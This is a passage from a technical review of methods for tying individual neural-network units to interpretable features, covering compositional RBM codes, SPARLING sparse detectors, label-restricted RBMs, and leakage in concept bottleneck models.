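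Their theory distinguishes this "compositional" regime from two others. In one, a single hidden unit stores a whole pattern (a local code). In the other, all hidden units are weakly active. The compositional regime requires that most weights be near zero and the rest strong, that hidden units not respond to weak inputs, and that the pixel biases keep a suitable share of pixels on. The theory predicts that the number of strongly active units grows as the share of nonzero weights falls, and the trained machines matched this prediction.

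These hidden units were graded, and about 140 of them were weakly active in a typical digit. An on-off version would have to turn each of those fully on or off. Tubiana and Monasson say that simulations with on-off hidden units showed "no qualitative change". They also found that the generated image changed gradually as they replaced more of the strongly active units. That fits the idea that units stand for parts of a digit, but a stroke is a small feature, and no single unit stands for a whole digit such as 7.

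### A supervised task and very few active units

Training a network on a task that depends on the features can also help tie units to them, even without labels for the features themselves. In *Sparling*, Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2026) tested this with a task called DigitCircle. The input is a noisy 100-by-100-pixel image of three to six different digits in a rough circle. The network has to list the digits counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. The training data include the correct list but not where the digits are in the image.

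The first half of the network applies ten detectors to a small window around every pixel, which gives 100,000 units. The second half takes only those units as input. An image contains 4.5 digits on average, so an ideal code would have 0.0045% of its units on.

The SPARLING training method enforces sparsity with a threshold for each detector. Values below the threshold become zero, and the method keeps adjusting it so that the desired share of values exceeds it. Starting at the final density prevents the network from learning, so training begins with a dense code. Each time accuracy passes a target, the method cuts the permitted density by a quarter.

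The table compares SPARLING with an ordinary L1 penalty. "Mix-ups" are detections that fall on a real digit but come from the wrong detector, after the researchers have matched detectors to digits as well as possible:

| Training | Active units | Mix-ups | Error in the final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, moderate penalty | 4.6% | 47.8% | 2.9% |
| L1, stronger penalty | 0.021% | 45.7% | 70.3% |
| SPARLING | 0.005% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

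With the moderate penalty, the network produced fairly accurate lists, but its units were unreadable, whereas SPARLING's units nearly always matched the digits. Allowing two or three times as many active units often led to many more mix-ups. Giving all ten detectors the same firing rate also mattered a great deal. When Gupta and colleagues fixed only the average rate, some detectors covered several digits. Equal rates probably suit this task because no digit is much rarer than the others.

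They repeated the experiment with images of mathematical formulas and with recordings of spoken digits, including speakers who were not in the training data. Average error stayed below 10% on every measure except one. In the formulas, the detectors never found fraction bars and often missed symbols such as parentheses, because the network could infer them from the rest of the formula.

The researchers then tested whether the detectors' outputs controlled the answer. They took 1,000 inputs that the network had handled correctly, changed every detection of one kind into another, such as each 3 into an *x*, and reran the second half of the network. The output had to match the expected new answer exactly, so any unintended change counted as a failure. It matched in 99.3% of cases for DigitCircle, 86.1% for formulas and 93.4% for speech. The researchers avoided most unfamiliar codes; in DigitCircle,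 for example, they never created a second copy of a digit. This is one of the most convincing causal tests of learned units, although each swap turns one unit off and another on. The active units also vary in strength, but at this density, rounding their strengths to 16 levels barely affected accuracy.

Gupta and colleagues prove that the detectors must be right if the final answers are accurate enough. The network must use the true density, and the features, which they call motifs, must meet three conditions:

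- Motifs can't lie close together.
- A motif's appearance can't depend on where it is or on what surrounds it, and the background must look statistically the same everywhere.
- The task can't ignore any kind of motif or treat two kinds as interchangeable.

The detectors' error is then less than *k* times the error in the final answers, where

*k* = 16*m*²*wn*(*n* − 1) / (*M*α²)

DigitCircle has *n* = 10 kinds of motif and an average of *M* = 4.5 motifs per image, with the most common kind occurring *m* = 0.45 times. The area around a motif contains *w* = 1,089 positions. The researchers put α, which measures how often changing a motif changes the answer, above 0.25. At α = 0.25, *k* is about 1.1 million, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one answer in a million is wrong. The experiments worked far better than the theorem guarantees.

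Natural data were harder. In RNA splicing, a cell cuts and rejoins RNA partly according to where proteins bind to it. These binding sites can overlap, which breaks the first condition. SPARLING's units identified the kind of site better than random guesses did, but missed more sites.

### Confining a labelled feature to one unit

Friede and colleagues also trained versions of their discrete model with labels for 100 or 1,000 images. They could specify how many values each factor takes. Object size has two values in their pictures of a robot arm, so its unit had only two permitted states, like an on-off unit. Changing one unit's state while holding the others fixed could change the object's size, its colour, the camera angle or the background on its own. Object shape and the arm's position remained partly mixed.

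Restricted Boltzmann machines offer a more direct method for strictly on-off units. In *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries*, Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson (2022) first trained ordinary machines on faces, digits, protein sequences and a physical model of magnetism. A simple classifier could predict labels from the inputs to all the hidden units, but changing the few most relevant units was not enough to set the label.

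Their solution uses the labels to compute one number for each pixel, *q*ᵢ, which is the covariance between that pixel and the label. Every hidden unit except one must then satisfy

Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ = 0

Suppose two pixels have covariances of 0.2 and 0.1 with the label. A restricted hidden unit could have weights of 1 and −2, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0, but not weights of 1 and 1, which give 0.3. No weighted sum of the restricted units' inputs can then predict the label better than chance, so the remaining unit has to carry the information about the label.

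They applied this to black-and-white versions of celebrity photographs, using 5,000 on-off hidden units. In one machine the free unit controlled glasses, and in another it controlled smiling. Flipping this unit while the machine was generating a face made the glasses or smile appear or disappear, and most other facial features initially stayed the same.

Here the researchers flip a truly on-off unit in a model of natural images, but this isn't a strict flip test because the other hidden units can change afterwards. They illustrate the result with sample faces, which don't measure how often an unintended attribute changes. If the people with glasses in the photographs were also older on average, the free unit might carry some information about age too.

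The restriction also removes only the information that can be recovered from a weighted sum. Other units could still represent the label jointly, as the two units of code B represent shape. In the magnetism data, more flexible classifiers could still partly recover the label after the researchers also restricted pairs of units.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues measure how much this arrangement worsens the fit by the drop in the log-probability that the machine assigns to new data, compared with an unrestricted machine. The drop was generally large when they restricted every hidden unit, and smaller when they left one unit free. For the magnetism data, the machine with one free unit reproduced all the physical quantities they measured, and they concluded that the restriction had reorganised the code without harming the fit.

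### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

If every feature has a label, matching units to features is ordinary classification. In *Learning Sparsity of Representations with Discrete Latent Variables*, for example, Xu, Onoro Rubio and colleagues (2021) trained codes with a fixed maximum number of active units to match tags, and predicted the tags better than earlier methods on several collections. It is harder to make a network base its decisions only on the labelled features.

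Concept bottleneck models try to tie individual units to features. They first predict labelled concepts, such as whether an animal has stripes, and then use the concept units to predict a final answer, such as the species. A person who sees a wrongly predicted concept should be able to correct it and get a better answer.

A concept unit usually holds a continuous number, so its exact value can also carry information about the species, a weakness researchers call leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. Someone who changes a leaky "stripes" unit may therefore also change other information it carries.

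An obvious remedy is to pass on only a yes-no prediction for each concept, which discards the exact value, but the unit's mistakes can still leak other information. Suppose two species are equally common and half the animals in each are striped. A unit for stripes wrongly comes on for a fifth of the unstriped animals in the first species, wrongly stays off for a fifth of the striped animals in the second, and makes no other mistakes. It's right 90% of the time, but it's on for 60% of the first species and 40% of the second, so its output helps predict the species even though stripes are equally common in both.

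Almudévar and colleagues instead penalise everything in a unit that its concept doesn't explain. For a yes-no concept, the penalty is the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it's absent. This pulls a continuous unit towards two values. They report that their models were easier to interpret and responded better to interventions than existing alternatives.

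Several studies from 2026 measure leakage directly. One of them, *Measuring What Matters*, computes how much more a predicted concept reveals about the final answer than the true concept does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concept units scored 0.098 and 0.108. A fourth design scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image rather than from the concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that the concepts explain the decision. Each score comes from a single training run.

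*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that accounts for how concepts depend on each other. One test retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels are unrelated to the image and the answer. A model that still classifies well must be getting its information some other way, which is called leakage. The new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A competing model leaked strongly because it used continuous concept values.

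High accuracy doesn't show that the concepts matter either. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that enough random, meaningless concepts can preserve all the information needed to separate the classes. It proposes arranging decisions in a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. Random concepts could still separate the classes, but the number needed would be multiplied by the number of branching points.

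Removing leakage can make a model less accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete. If two species share every labelled concept, a model that uses only those concepts can't tell them apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting some models to their bottleneck can greatly reduce their performance. A model may therefore need additional unlabelled units, and the concept labels don't tie those units to single interpretable features.

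### Natural data and flip tests

Most of these successes depend on data with known factors, and the tests that changed units vary in strictness:

| Work | Help with the features | Unit values | Most natural data | Test of changing units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friede and colleagues | None, or labels for up to 1,000 images | Up to 64 | Pictures of a robot arm | One unit at a time, judged by eye, with labels |
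| Hsu and colleagues | None | 10 | Photographs of a robot arm | One unit at a time, judged by eye |
| Tubiana and Monasson | None | Graded | Handwritten digits | Groups of units |
| Gupta and colleagues | Answers to a related task | Graded, mostly zero | RNA, with weak results | Measured swaps, on artificial data only |
| Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues | Feature labels | On or off | Face photographs | One unit, with the others free to change |

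Even the robot photographs are natural only in a limited sense, because the experimenters controlled every factor and varied each one independently, unlike in ordinary photographs. The methods without labels also benefited from prior information about how many features there were. Hsu and colleagues set the number of units to twice the number of factors, and DigitCircle had ten detectors for its ten digits.

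Only the face experiment in the table flips a strictly on-off unit in a model of everyday photographs, and the researchers chose its feature beforehand. SPARLING has the strongest measured evidence of control without feature labels, but only for artificial inputs. A closer test of the original hope would be to train on-off units on natural data without feature labels, name each unit using one set of examples, and then measure what flipping it changes on a different set.
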